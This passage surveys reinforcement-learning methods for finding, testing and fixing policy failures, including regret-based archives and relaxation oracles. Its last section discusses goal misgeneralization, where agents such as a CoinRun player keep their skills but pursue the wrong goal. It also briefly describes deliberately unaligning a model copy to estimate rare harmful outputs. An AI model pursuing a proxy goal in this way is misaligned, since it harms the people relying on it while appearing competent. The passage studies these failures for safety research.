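A predictor trained on old failures can miss new kinds of failure. Suppose that late in training the car learns a faster line through the bend and sometimes clips the barrier. No earlier version drove that way, so the record contains no such crash. The predictor could also miss failures caused by forgetting. If earlier versions braked well on ice and the finished car has lost the skill, most icy runs in the record are safe, and the predictor will probably rate ice as safe.

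A blind spot in the predictor slows a search for failures, but it harms an estimate of the failure rate more. The tester rarely runs the starts that the predictor wrongly rates as safe, so the estimate is usually too low. Occasionally one of those starts does produce a failure, which gets so much weight that the estimate becomes far too high.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not enough if the finished agent fails in entirely new ways, and describe two safeguards. First, the humanoid predictor compares each start with the 32 most similar ones in the record. If none is close, the predicted probability of failure moves towards one half, so the predictor rates unfamiliar starts as risky. Second, a tester can run random tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the amount of testing. In their two tasks, the estimated failure rates settled near the true rates,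 which suggests that the predictor missed no large group of failures there.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which estimates how often language models make rare errors, uses another safeguard. It mixes ordinary cases into the skewed distribution. If a tenth of the draws are ordinary, no single failure can count as more than ten failures in the estimate.

Other researchers deliberately create a weaker agent instead of relying on past ones. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate how often a language model responds to a fixed prompt with a particular rare kind of output. They alter a copy of the model until it produces that output often, sample from the copy, and correct the count with importance sampling. The copy can be trained without any examples of the rare output. In the tests that were easiest to verify, the method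 was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling for events rarer than 1 in 10 million. Those events were defined by whether certain words appeared in the output, and the models were small, so the result doesn't yet show that the method works for harmful behaviour in a large model. The tester also has to specify the failure in advance.

### Putting failures back into training

Uesato and colleagues suggested training on the failures they found, but they did not try it. The closest they came was choosing among 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved during training. The failure rate rose and fell across versions, and the last was not among the safest. They attribute this to the agent falling too rarely during training for its failure rate to drop reliably. Forgetting could produce the same pattern, but they did not check whether later versions fell from starts that earlier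 ones had handled.

After 500,000 random test episodes, 36 of the 50 versions had never fallen, so the tester could not rank them. With the predictor, the tester could pick a version that fell less than a third as often as the one chosen by random testing.

Biagiola and Tonella resumed training on the failures their searches had found, and the agents learned to handle them. This confirms that the failures were avoidable. They don't report whether the agents became safer from other starting states or lost any earlier skills.

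In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, a paper on self-driving cars, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) train a risk predictor on the current policy's own successes and failures. They use it to choose the situations in which a copy of the policy, called the specialist, trains next. They make a small share of these choices without using predicted risk, so that no situation is ruled out. Because the predictor learns from the current policy, its data include new kinds of failure, but it has fewer failures to learn from as the policy improves.

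In a simulated robot-arm task with reinforcement learning, 17 rounds of this training cut the failure rate from 5.84% to 2.08%. After 12 rounds, the rate was 2.34%, compared with 3.36% for training on randomly chosen situations.

Concentrating on failures can make a policy worse. In two of three other robot-arm tasks, where the policy learned by imitating expert demonstrations, the specialist failed more often overall than the policy it started from. He et al. therefore kept the original policy and used the risk predictor to decide, at the start of each episode, which of the two should act.

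| Task | Original policy | Specialist alone | Both, chosen by predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO (simulated) | 1.87% | 2.13% | 1.40% |
| RoboTwin (simulated) | 14.40% | 16.30% | 13.30% |
| Physical robot | 11.15% | 6.05% | 3.72% |

The physical results are imprecise because they come from only 50 trials. On RoboTwin, extra training on random situations did even more harm, raising the failure rate to 20.70%, so the focus on failures can't be the only cause of the harm. The specialist still has its losses, but keeping the original policy prevents most of them from affecting the result. Over 1,000 RoboTwin episodes, the combined system succeeded in 19 where the original policy had failed, and failed in 8 where the original had succeeded.

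## Test oracles that tell when a policy could have done better

Biagiola and Tonella had to retrain their agents to confirm that failures were avoidable. A *test oracle* is meant to determine this before retraining, so that training can concentrate on *failure states*, where the policy does badly although a better outcome was possible. In 2025, researchers put such an oracle inside the training loop and restarted training from the failure states it found.

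### The oracle problem

To recognize a program's wrong output, a tester has to know something about the right one, and often nobody does. *Gimitest* (2026), which describes a policy-testing tool, traces this *oracle problem* in software testing back to 1982. For a policy, the right output is the best result achievable from a state. According to *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023), deciding whether a policy falls short of that result is as hard as finding the best plan. An exact solver can do this for small puzzles, but not for most tasks that call for a neural network.

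To prove a fault, however, a tester only needs to show that a better result was possible, not find the best one. Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging a Policy*, analysed oracles that use optimistic and pessimistic bounds on the best result. A policy that does worse than the pessimistic bound is certainly at fault. If its result lies between the two bounds, the oracle can't determine whether the policy is at fault.

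### Comparing a state with a harder one

*Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to get such evidence from the policy itself. Suppose the car on the grid track meets a parked van after the bend and crashes in 5% of runs. A tester removes the van, and the car now crashes in 20% of runs. The car could have driven as if the van were still there and crashed in at most 5% of runs, so the policy is at fault on the clear road, however difficult the bend is. A neural network can make this mistake because removing the van changes its input, perhaps to one that was rare in training.

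In general, state t *relaxes* state s if, for every policy that starts from s, some policy starting from t succeeds whenever the first one does, given the same random events. Let P(π, s) be the probability that policy π fails from s, and let P*(s) be the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve there. If π fails more often from the easier state t, then

P(π, t) > P(π, s) ≥ P*(s) ≥ P*(t)

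The tester observed the first inequality. The second holds because no policy does better than the best one, and the third because t is easier than s. Together they show that π fails from t more often than it has to, and the tester never needs to compute P*.

The same argument works for returns, provided that the best return from t is at least as high as the best return from s. It then gives a minimum for the regret:

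Regret(t) ≥ V^π(s) − V^π(t)

If the reward is +1 for finishing and −1 for crashing, without discounting, the car's average return is 0.9 with the van and 0.6 on the clear road, so its regret on the clear road is at least 0.3.

The tool *π-fuzz* collects test states by taking random actions and keeps only those that differ enough from the states it already has. It tries up to 500 slightly harder versions of each test state, and reports the original as a failure state if the policy does better in one of them. Large changes don't help, because a policy that does badly in the original state will almost certainly fail in a much harder one too.

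In Highway, one of the test tasks, the agent has to avoid other cars on a two-lane road. The tool made a state harder by adding a car at a safe distance. Highway was small enough for the researchers to compute the best possible result from each state. A perfect oracle found an average of 588.7 failure states per run, and π-fuzz found 553.2 of them, or 94%.

In Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to land on its legs, Eniser and colleagues searched for ways to avoid crashing from the states where the policy had crashed. They found that at least half of the crashes were unavoidable. Without this check, training that restarted from all of those states would have wasted much of its practice.

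The oracle misses any failure that occurs in both the original state and the easier one, which is a large gap. If the car brakes too late on ice with or without the van, for example, the comparison shows no difference. A policy can therefore pass every comparison and still be poor, which is why *Gimitest* calls such relations necessary but not sufficient for correctness. The method also needs a simulator that can load edited states, and someone who knows which edits make a task easier. In many tasks, removing obstacles or adding fuel is an obvious choice. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* derives the comparisons automatically, but only in classical planning, where a complete formal model of the task is available.

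A second policy can also show that a better result was possible. *Learning from the Test* (2026) trains a "challenger" agent and compares its results with those of the policy under test. In MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, the number of failures found depended heavily on how the challenger learned. A challenger trained by simple imitation exposed 1,243 failures on average, while one trained with BCQ, an algorithm that learns from recorded data, exposed 3,752. In some tasks, another type of challenger earned more reward than the BCQ one but found fewer failures. This can happen because a challenger only has to beat the policy in the states where the policy is weak. The method misses a failure if both the challenger and the policy do badly in that state.

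### Restarting training from the failures

Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, used a relaxation oracle during training. Their method, *testing-guided training*, has three steps:

1. Before training, generate a pool of 500 or 1,000 pairs of states, each made up of a state and an easier version of it.
2. After every 2% of training, test the current policy on the whole pool and add the failure states to a collection.
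3. Start each training episode either from a state in the collection, with probability p*, or from an ordinary start.

The full π-fuzz oracle would have been too slow to test 1,000 states 50 times each. The doctoral thesis *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models* (Enişer, 2025) reports about 10 seconds per state in Lunar Lander. At that rate, the tests would take about 140 hours.

Testing-guided training uses a rule that needs less computation. It runs the policy N times from each state in a pair, and counts the easier state as a failure state only if it gives the lower return in all N comparisons. With N = 10, two equally good states would produce this result by chance about once in 1,000 tests. But if the policy did worse from the easier state in 90% of comparisons, the rule would still miss the failure 65% of the time, though later tests give it more chances to catch it. A false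 alarm does little damage because it only adds one more starting state.

Testing the same pool repeatedly can also reveal forgetting. If the policy handles a state early on but later fails in it, the next test can detect the failure and add the state to the collection. The method does not detect forgetting in states outside the pool.

The collection is a *multiset*, so it can hold several copies of the same state. A state that fails five tests goes in five times, so training restarts from it five times as often as from a state that failed once. As with the danger buffer in intrinsic fear, the algorithm never removes anything. The drawback is that old failures can outweigh new ones. A state that failed the first ten tests and none since still gets ten times as much practice as one that has just failed for the first time.

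The probability p* depends on how steady the policy's recent returns are. The algorithm divides the last k returns by the largest of them, and computes the average change Δ from each one to the next. Then

p* = α(1 − Δ)

where α sets the maximum. Take returns of 8, 10 and 9, with α = 0.5. Dividing by 10 gives 0.8, 1.0 and 0.9. The changes are 0.2 and 0.1, so Δ is 0.15 and p* is 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425. About 42% of the next episodes would start from a failure state. If the returns were 2, 10 and 3 instead, p* would drop to 0.125, and training would go back mostly to ordinary starts until the policy settled down.

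The formula measures only how steady the return is, so a policy stuck at a return of 2 gets the maximum share of restarts, just like one that is steady at 10. Comparing the policy's current return from ordinary starts with its own earlier best would probably be safer.

### Results in six tasks

Eniser and colleagues compared their method with standard training in six simulated tasks, with five runs each. They tested the policies throughout training, grouped them by the reward they earned, and compared the number of failure states within each group. Without this grouping, a method could seem to reduce failures just by producing better or worse policies overall.

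| Task | Pairs in pool | Effect on the number of failure states |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 1,000 | Clear reduction at every reward level |
| Highway | 1,000 | Clear reduction at every reward level |
| Go To Object (grid world) | 500 | Reduction at the two highest reward levels, mixed below |
| Dynamic Obstacle (grid world) | 500 | Slight reduction at every level |
| Intersection (driving) | 500 | Reduction at some levels, increase at another |
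| Bipedal (walking robot) | 1,000 | Reduction at rewards of 230 to 250, little change elsewhere |

Overall, two results were clear gains, two were mild gains and two were mixed. Guided training produced high-reward policies slightly less often than standard training, but it always produced some.

Enişer's thesis reports a similar experiment with less encouraging results. Enişer favoured recent failures when choosing restarts, but kept all the old ones so that the policy would not "forget" them. Over six runs, Enişer compared the policies with the fewest failures at a given reward. Guided training reduced failures in Highway without lowering reward. In Lunar Lander it helped only when Enişer accepted a 3% lower reward, and for the walking robot it didn't help. The comparison left out guided runs that never reached the reward of standard training, which makes guided training look better than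 it was.

Neither experiment shows much about robustness. The 2025 paper drew its restart states and its test states from the same pool, so the policy may have learned those cases without becoming safer elsewhere. The oracle reports a failure only when the policy does better in the harder state, so the number of recorded failures would also fall if the policy got worse in the harder states. Grouping the policies by reward makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The researchers also counted only total failures, without tracking whether the policy started failing again in states it had learned to handle.

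To explain the weak results, they suggest that practice on failures, meant to remedy one kind of forgetting, can cause another. In a hard task like Bipedal, they write, the policy quickly forgets how to act from the ordinary starts once it trains on failure states. It then relearns the ordinary starts, forgets the failure states, and keeps alternating without improving. They offer this as a hypothesis, without measurements, but it fits how shared weights behave.

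If the collection holds too few failure states, the policy can overfit to them. With only three states and a p* of 0.4, for example, each state begins about 13% of all episodes. Go To Object had few failure states, so the researchers lowered α there from 0.5 to 0.35. Larger values could reduce the reward from ordinary starts. Methods like this will have this problem more often as the policy improves, because there will be fewer new failures to find.

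### Solving for states with a bad action

π-fuzz can only test states that its random walks reach. Serrano and Warren (2019), in *Introspection Learning*, instead used an *SMT solver*, a program that looks for a solution to a set of logical and numerical constraints. A small neural network is a mathematical formula, so the solver can search for an input that leads the network to choose a particular action.

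In Lunar Lander, the constraints describe a spacecraft that is already to one side of the landing zone and an agent that chooses to move further away. The solver may find such a state, prove that none exists in the chosen region, or run out of time. Training treats each state the solver finds as the end of an episode with a reward of −100 and stores it in the replay buffer, so the agent learns from the mistake without having made it.

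Instead of an oracle, this approach relies on a human judgement that a certain action is always wrong in a certain region. The researchers prove that the added penalties leave the best policies unchanged if all of those policies already avoid the forbidden actions. The procedure never runs the simulator to check what a forbidden action would have led to, so a mistaken judgement trains the policy to avoid an action that is sometimes right.

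Over 20 runs, agents with the extra training solved Lunar Lander in an average of 893 episodes, whereas the standard agent on average failed to solve it within 500,000 steps. The solver also provided a measure of robustness:

| Solver result (average) | Standard agent | With Introspection Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Bad state found | 68% | 42% |
| Proof that none exists | 6% | 24% |
| Out of time | 26% | 34% |

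The agent had trained on these regions, among others. In a different set of regions, the share with a bad state fell only from 1.4% to 0.6%, and the share with a proof rose from 83.3% to 85.3%. The protection was mostly specific to the cases used in training.

In Cliff Walk, a small grid with a fatal edge, the researchers could check every relevant cell at each step without a solver. They counted the cells from which the agent would have walked off the edge. Over all of training, this count averaged 112 with their method and 29,501 without it. The method reduced the episodes needed to solve the task only from 229 to 208, so most of its benefit was safer training.

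The solver also detected forgetting that the agents' scores did not show. For the Lunar Lander agents, it proved more regions safe early in training than at the end. Serrano and Warren think the schedule was probably responsible, since the search for bad states stopped once the average reward passed a threshold. The agents landed well by then, so they probably forgot what they had learned about states they no longer visited. A replay buffer of 100,000 transitions also doesn't keep stored mistakes permanently.

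The method may also find states that satisfy the constraints but that the agent can never reach. Each search considers only a single action, so it misses failures that build up over several reasonable-looking steps. The Lunar Lander network had only eight inputs and two layers of 32 units, and the researchers say the solver would struggle with large inputs such as video.

### Failures that the agent cannot see

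All of these methods assume that the policy can improve with practice. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) studies failures that practice can't fix. Its example is a car that learned to drive in a simulator without ambulances. On a real road, the car should pull over if an ambulance is behind it and otherwise keep driving, but its inputs are the same in both cases, so it has to choose the same action.

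Restarting training from the ambulance states would only teach the car to pull over on empty roads as well. A driver who could see the ambulance could have done better, but no policy with this car's inputs could have. Whether a state counts as a failure therefore depends on what the policy can observe.

The oracle is a teacher who can see a feature the agent can't. From the teacher's feedback, the agent learns to predict its *blind spots*, states in which its usual action is unacceptable in at least one real situation that looks the same to it. The agent keeps its policy but asks for help when it reaches a likely blind spot.

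Learning the map is harder than collecting labels, because the labels can be ambiguous. One report of an unacceptable action proves that a state is a blind spot, but a hundred reports of acceptable actions don't prove that it is safe, because the ambulance may not have turned up yet. If the teacher demonstrates the task instead of judging the agent, their actions may differ even when both are fine. A statistical procedure estimates how reliable each kind of label is and combines the labels for each state. A classifier then extends the result to states that the teacher never saw, which works only if the hidden feature correlates with a visible one, as being an ambulance correlates with a vehicle's size.

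In a version of the game *FlappyBird*, a bird that had learned to fly high encountered copper pipes, which it couldn't tell from steel ones. It lost 100 points for flying high near the copper pipes. The teacher was a program that had access to the best policy, and in the results below it flagged only serious mistakes.

| How the agent decided when to ask | Average reward | Share of steps with a question |
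|---|---|---|
| Never asked | −316 | 0% |
| Map from demonstrations, every difference counted as an error | −186 | 23% |
| Map from demonstrations, teacher reviewed the differences | −373 | 5% |
| Map from corrections of the agent's own actions | −125 | 14% |
| Always asked | 13 | 100% |

Corrections worked best because they covered the states that the agent got into. An expert avoids danger, so its demonstrations contain little about the states near it. In the third row, the teacher had judged the agent's first few deviations acceptable, so the agent didn't ask, flew too high, and reached states that no demonstration covered. Even with the best map, the agent scored far lower than when it always asked. Ramakrishnan and colleagues had given an unnecessary question the same weight as a missed error. A lower threshold for asking would raise the reward, but the agent would ask more questions.

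### Repairing a policy at its failure points

Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta (2021), in *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization*, tried to correct individual failures in a trained policy while changing the rest as little as possible. Their oracle scores the policy against a written safety rule, such as a limit on how far a lander may tilt near the ground, and the score falls below zero when the policy breaks the rule. Some landings earned rewards above 200 because they were smooth, but counted as failures because they were too far from the flags.

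The search uses *Bayesian optimisation*, which builds a statistical model of how the safety score depends on conditions such as the starting speed or the weight of a pole. It runs each new test under the conditions where, according to the model, the score could fall furthest. Each search ran at most 200 tests.

For every failed run, the method finds the first state in which the policy's action breaks the rule. It then trains a second network, the sub-policy, from the states just before that point. The sub-policy is rewarded as normal, minus a penalty for breaking the rule. The repair uses only runs in which the sub-policy never breaks the rule, so it corrects only failures shown to be avoidable. If the sub-policy finds no safe run, either none exists or the sub-policy has not learned enough, and the method cannot distinguish between the two.

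The repair itself adjusts the original policy π towards the sub-policy π_c. For an action a that the sub-policy took in state s, the update raises the ratio

r = π(a | s) / π_c(a | s)

until it reaches 1 + ε, where ε is a small constant. Beyond that point the update has no further effect, which limits the change. The result is a single policy, unlike the pair of policies that He and colleagues kept.

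The researchers compared the repaired policy with three policies trained from scratch, all of which had a penalty for breaking the rule. They searched each policy for failures:

| Task | Original policy | New policy, ordinary runs | New policy, failed runs only | New policy, both | Repaired policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 174 | 179 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Pendulum | 80 | 89 | 102 | 0 | 89 |
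| Walking robot | 41 | 45 | 145 | 41 | 0 |
| Lunar Lander | 41 | 42 | 18 | 5 | 0 |

The Pendulum result is uncertain because the paper's table lists 89 failures after repair, while its text reports none for any task. In the other three tasks, a new search of 200 tests found no failures in the repaired policy. This is better evidence than re-running the stored failures would be, although the search covered the same rule and the same range of conditions.

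When trained on failed runs alone, the walking robot had more than three times as many failures as it had under the original policy. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta explain that the new policy failed in new ways because it had not retained the original's good behaviour. Adding ordinary runs to the training brought the number of failures back to 41, but no lower.

Repair also took fewer training steps than retraining. For the walking robot, training the sub-policy took 2.8 million steps and adjusting the original policy took 20,000, compared with 8 million for the new policy trained on both kinds of run. These figures leave out the steps used to train the original policy, which an engineer with a finished product already has.

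To check that the new policy otherwise behaved like the old one, the researchers measured how much the two policies differed in the states they visited over 1,000 runs. The average difference was small for Cart-Pole and the lander and larger for the other two tasks. Because the measure reflects overall similarity, a policy could score well while losing a rare skill. The method also needs a safety score that changes smoothly with the run, and it can't yet handle rules about the order of events, such as slowing down before changing lanes.

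## An archive of states ranked by regret

Testing-guided training fixes its pool of test states before training starts, so it can't add states that the policy first reaches during training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) instead collects states from the policy's own runs in an archive. Its method, *RARE* (regret and state restoration in evaluation-based deep reinforcement learning), regularly tests the policy from the archived states, estimates its regret in each, and concentrates training where regret is highest.

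### Go-Explore: an archive for exploration

RARE builds on *Go-Explore*, which was a response to tasks where rewards are rare. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *First return, then explore*, argue that learning algorithms explore such tasks badly for two reasons. They lose track of promising places they have already reached, and the random actions they take to explore stop them from getting back there. Go-Explore repeats four steps:

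1. Pick a state from the archive, favouring those it has rarely visited.
2. Return to that state, usually by loading it into the simulator.
3. Explore from there, for example with 100 random actions in an Atari game.
4. Add any new kind of state to the archive.

Go-Explore limits the size of its archive by grouping similar states into *cells* and keeping one state per cell. In Atari games, two screens belong to the same cell if their low-resolution versions look the same. A new state replaces the stored one if the route to it earned a higher score or was shorter.

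The action sequences this search finds may fail if anything unexpected happens, so a second phase trains a policy on the best ones while adding random disturbances. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the resulting policies scored 43,791 on average, compared with a previous best of 11,618. In a simulated task where a robot arm had to put an object on a shelf, PPO earned no reward in a billion frames, while Go-Explore's policies succeeded in 99% of trials.

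The archive keeps Go-Explore from losing track of places it has visited, but it doesn't record whether the current policy can handle them. Go-Explore is equally likely to return to two cells it has visited equally often, even if the policy crosses one safely and usually crashes in the other.

### Which states enter the archive

Gros and colleagues tested RARE mainly on *Racetrack*, a driving game much like the grid-track example. The car's state includes its position and speed, and each action changes the speed by at most one unit in each direction. Some of these changes fail at random, as they might on a slippery road. Reaching the goal line earns 100 points and hitting a wall loses 20.

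An earlier version of the method tested the policy only from the task's ordinary starts. Müller (2022), in *DSMC Evaluation Stages with Restart*, illustrates the shortcoming with an agent that reached the goal from the starting line 80% of the time but drove badly everywhere except on the left of the map. The agent still did most of its training on the left. Müller therefore stored states from the agent's runs as extra starts, and RARE develops that design.

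RARE gives each visited state a *relevance* score, using one of two rules. One looks for a jump in the network's estimate of the return to expect:

|V(sₜ) − (V(sₜ₊₁) + rₜ)|

Suppose the car's estimated return is 0.8 on the straight and −0.5 one step later, when it enters the bend too fast. With no reward in between, the relevance is 1.3. Either one of the estimates is wrong or something has just sharply reduced the return the car can expect, and both are reasons to practise there.

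The other rule measures novelty with *random network distillation*. A network with fixed random weights assigns a number to every state, and a second network learns to predict that number for the states the agent visits. The second network predicts poorly on unfamiliar states, so a large error indicates novelty.

### Cutting the archive to size

Before each evaluation, RARE merges the new states with the old archive and cuts the result to a fixed size. The archive held between 127 and 292 states in Racetrack, depending on the map, but only 17 in a second task with about 30 billion possible states.

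One pruning rule sorts the states into clusters and keeps the most relevant state in each. The other starts with the most relevant state overall and repeatedly adds the state farthest from those it has already kept:

next state = argmaxₛ minₛ′ ‖s − s′‖

where s′ runs over the kept states. If the first kept state is at position 2 on a line and the others are at 3, 6 and 9, the rule adds 9 next, because it is 7 away. It then adds 6, which is 3 from its nearest kept neighbour, before 3, which is only 1 away.

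Neither rule uses regret, so when a nearby state is more novel, RARE can discard a state in which the policy still fails. Its memory of failures is therefore less permanent than the danger buffer in intrinsic fear.

Müller compared four ways of choosing states: at random, by novelty, by a drop in estimated value, and by taking the state five steps before each crash. When the stored states were far enough apart, no method was clearly best across the maps. Spacing out the stored states may therefore matter more than the choice of relevance measure.

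### Scoring each state by simulation

Every 10,000 training episodes, RARE tests the policy from all archived states and all ordinary starts. It uses *deep statistical model checking*, which runs the policy from a state repeatedly until the estimated score is accurate enough. The score E can be the average return or the probability of reaching the goal, rescaled if necessary to lie between 0 and 1. The guarantee has the form

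P(error > ε) < κ

During training, Gros and colleagues set both ε and κ to 0.05 for goal-reaching probabilities. An estimate of 0.70 therefore means the true probability is between 0.65 and 0.75, with 95% confidence.

This accuracy is expensive. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives the number of runs that is always enough:

n = ln(2/κ) / (2ε²) ≈ 738

For the 151 archived states on one of the maps, that is about 111,000 runs per evaluation, 11 times the number of training episodes between evaluations. Procedures that stop early need fewer runs, especially for states where the policy nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. Even so, the evaluations could easily take more simulation than the training.

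The 100,000 training episodes don't include these runs, so RARE's advantage over ordinary deep Q-learning comes partly from extra computation. Scoring by return slowed training so much that Müller cut the number of repeats from five to three.

### Regret as a drop from the best past score

The regret estimate, which Gros and colleagues adapted from work on whole levels, is

R̂(s) = E_best(s) − E_π(s)

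Here E_π is the current policy's score, and E_best is the highest score from any earlier evaluation of a state close to s.

When both scores come from the same state, R̂ is never larger than the true regret, apart from sampling error, because no earlier policy can have done better than the best possible one. If an earlier policy got round the icy bend in 90% of runs and the current one does so in 30%, the estimated regret is 0.6. The estimate also measures forgetting directly, because it shows how far the policy has fallen below its own best. Each score can be off by 0.05, so a gap of 0.1 may be noise.

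If RARE has never scored a state near a new one, it sets the new state's E_best to 1, the maximum. A new state from which the policy always fails then has a regret of 1. For the car that starts on ice one cell before the barrier, this wastes one round of practice. At the next evaluation, that state's best past score is 0, so its regret is also 0.

A solvable state that the policy still can't solve also has an estimated regret of zero, as it does with the estimate in *Frontier Learning*. So does a state where the policy's success rate has risen from 20% to 50%, even if 90% is possible. RARE adds 0.2 to every regret, so such states still get some practice, but the estimate is better at finding lost skills than skills the policy has never had.

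### Protecting the ordinary starts

RAREID, one of RARE's two variants, uses regret to choose where episodes start. It has to divide training between archived states and ordinary starting states, because early experiments by Müller showed that too much training from archived states could make the agent forget how to act from the ordinary ones.

The balance depends on ψ, the policy's average score from the ordinary starts, which RARE keeps between 0.2 and 0.8. Archived states get the weight w = ψ and ordinary starts get w = 1 − ψ. The probability of starting in state s is then

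p(s) = w(s) · (R̂(s) + 0.2) / Σₛ′ w(s′) · (R̂(s′) + 0.2)

The formula in the paper has a different denominator, the sum of 1 − R̂(s′) + 0.2, so the probabilities don't add up to 1. The same formula had already appeared in a 2024 workshop version by Gros and colleagues. The error probably came from adapting Müller's formula, which has 1 − E in both the numerator and the denominator. Replacing 1 − E with R̂ in the numerator, but E with R̂ in the denominator, gives exactly the printed formula. The error doesn't change the states' relative probabilities, since they all share the same denominator.

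Suppose the grid track has two ordinary starts and three archived states, and the car scores 0.6 from both ordinary starts, so that ψ = 0.6:

| State | Best past score | Current score | Regret | w · (regret + 0.2) | Share of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary start A | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 12.5% |
| Ordinary start B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 12.5% |
| Icy bend | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 50% |
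| Gravel bend | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.12 | 12.5% |
| Ice, one cell before the barrier | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 12.5% |

With the printed denominator, the five probabilities would add up to only 0.18.

Half of all episodes now begin at the icy bend. If this practice lowers the car's score from the ordinary starts to 0.3, ψ falls to 0.3 as well. The regret at both ordinary starts rises to 0.4, and their combined share of episodes goes from 25% to 70%.

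Keeping ψ above zero lets a policy that never reaches the goal still train from the archive, where some states may be much closer to the goal. Keeping ψ below 1 ensures that the policy still practices from the ordinary starts after it has mastered them.

However, the share of episodes that begin in the archive differs from ψ. With two ordinary starts, 151 archived states and equal regrets, the ordinary starts would get only 5% of episodes even at ψ = 0.2. Normalising the two groups separately would give the archive a share of ψ, which would protect the ordinary starts better. It would also fit Müller's description, in which use of the archive is proportional to the average score from the ordinary starts.

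The other variant, RAREPR, begins half of its episodes from ordinary starts and half from the archive, and uses regret to set priorities in the replay buffer. Each transition gets the priority w(s₀) · (R̂(s₀) + 0.2), where s₀ is the state in which its episode began. In the example, a transition from an icy-bend episode has a priority of 0.48, so the network trains on it four times as often as on one from an ordinary start. The same priority applies to transitions late in the episode, when the car may be on an easy straight.

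The buffer can hold 100 million transitions and Racetrack training produces at most 10 million, so the buffer never discards a failure, unlike the sliding window in ordinary replay.

### Results in Racetrack and MiniGrid

On the map that Gros and colleagues use to illustrate the method, deep Q-learning reached the goal with a probability of 0.50, Go-Explore with 0.65 and RARE with 0.74. They also compared the methods on three standard maps, where RARE did about as well as the others on the easiest and better on the other two.

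The second task was a *MiniGrid* world, where the agent has to avoid moving obstacles and open a door on its way to the goal. Deep Q-learning never found the goal, with or without prioritised replay. Go-Explore found it, but both variants of RARE had higher returns and reached the goal more often. The paper shows these results as bar charts without exact values. The averages also leave out any agent that never reached the goal, which overstates the performance of a method that works well only in some runs.

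Much of this improvement probably comes from exploration. An agent that has never reached the goal has no skill to forget, but restarting closer to the goal still helps it, for reasons that have little to do with regret.

A separate test gives better evidence for ranking by regret. Gros and colleagues designed a map with narrow passages at the bottom, where random control failures limit how often any policy can succeed. They compared RARE with a version that ranks states by low score alone. That version kept training the policy in the bottom area after the policy had little left to gain there. RAREID, which selected training states by regret, achieved a higher return and reached the goal more often than its counterpart without regret.

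Müller tested the forerunner's agents by starting them from every cell of the map, which gives some indication of their robustness. On a maze map, most of the agents that used an archive did far better than the standard agents in areas away from the direct route. Müller suggests that this ability also helped them when they began at the starting line, because they could still reach the goal after leaving the route. But they had trained from restart points all over the same map, so the test doesn't show how they would handle a new one.

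Neither Müller nor Gros and colleagues report retention. RARE's repeated evaluations could provide it, at least for states that stay in the archive.

### When nearby states are not alike

RARE uses the distance between states to prune the archive and to find the best past score nearby. It measures this as the straight-line distance between the numbers that describe each state. Gros and colleagues note that this suits positions and speeds, but that other state descriptions may need a different measure.

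Even on a racetrack, distance can be a poor guide to which states are comparable. Two cells on opposite sides of a wall are close together, but one may be next to the goal and the other in a dead end. A state in which the car is going too fast to stop may also be close to one in which it is one unit slower and can still stop. If the policy has scored 0.9 from the slower state, the faster state gets a regret of 0.9 at every evaluation and keeps using up practice that could go to states where the policy could improve.

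*Lifting the RARE Algorithm to Continuous State and Action Spaces* (Scherer, 2025) reports that the original code sorts archived states by position alone. Scherer kept this simplification when applying RARE to simulated robots with continuous movement, and had to modify the simulator so it could restore saved states.

Scherer trained each method five times on a task where a robot had to drive round a circle without touching the walls. For a car-like robot, adding RARE to SAC, a standard algorithm for continuous control, raised the average survival rate at both difficulty levels that had walls. At the hardest level, a simpler robot trained with plain SAC survived almost every episode, and both RARE variants did considerably worse. Scherer ranked the archive by return, so training concentrated on states where the robot was losing reward, which are not always the states where it is most likely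 to crash.

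## Keeping high-regret levels so that a policy learns the intended goal

The failing policies described so far crashed, fell or got stuck. A policy can also fail by learning the wrong goal and pursuing it competently. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved that training on the levels with the highest regret can prevent this in principle. They then tested how well methods that store such levels prevent it in practice.

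### A mouse that runs to the corner

The main example is a simulated mouse that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. In nearly all of its training mazes the cheese is in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" earns almost as much as "go to the cheese". If the cheese is somewhere else in a new maze, a mouse that has learned the first rule will still find its way easily to the corner and stop there.

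In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent keeps its abilities in an unfamiliar situation but acts as if it were maximising a different reward from the one it was trained on. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In the training levels of CoinRun, a platform game, they always put the coin at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end, still dodging enemies and obstacles. Langosco and colleagues consider this potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states.

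Training can correct the mistake only in levels where the two goals call for different behaviour, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues call *distinguishing levels*. A maze with the cheese in the corner doesn't help, because both goals lead the mouse to the same place. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the problem, but they did not try smaller shares. In a maze task, they placed the cheese at random within a region around one corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, so a few exceptions to the wrong rule may not be enough for an agent to unlearn it.

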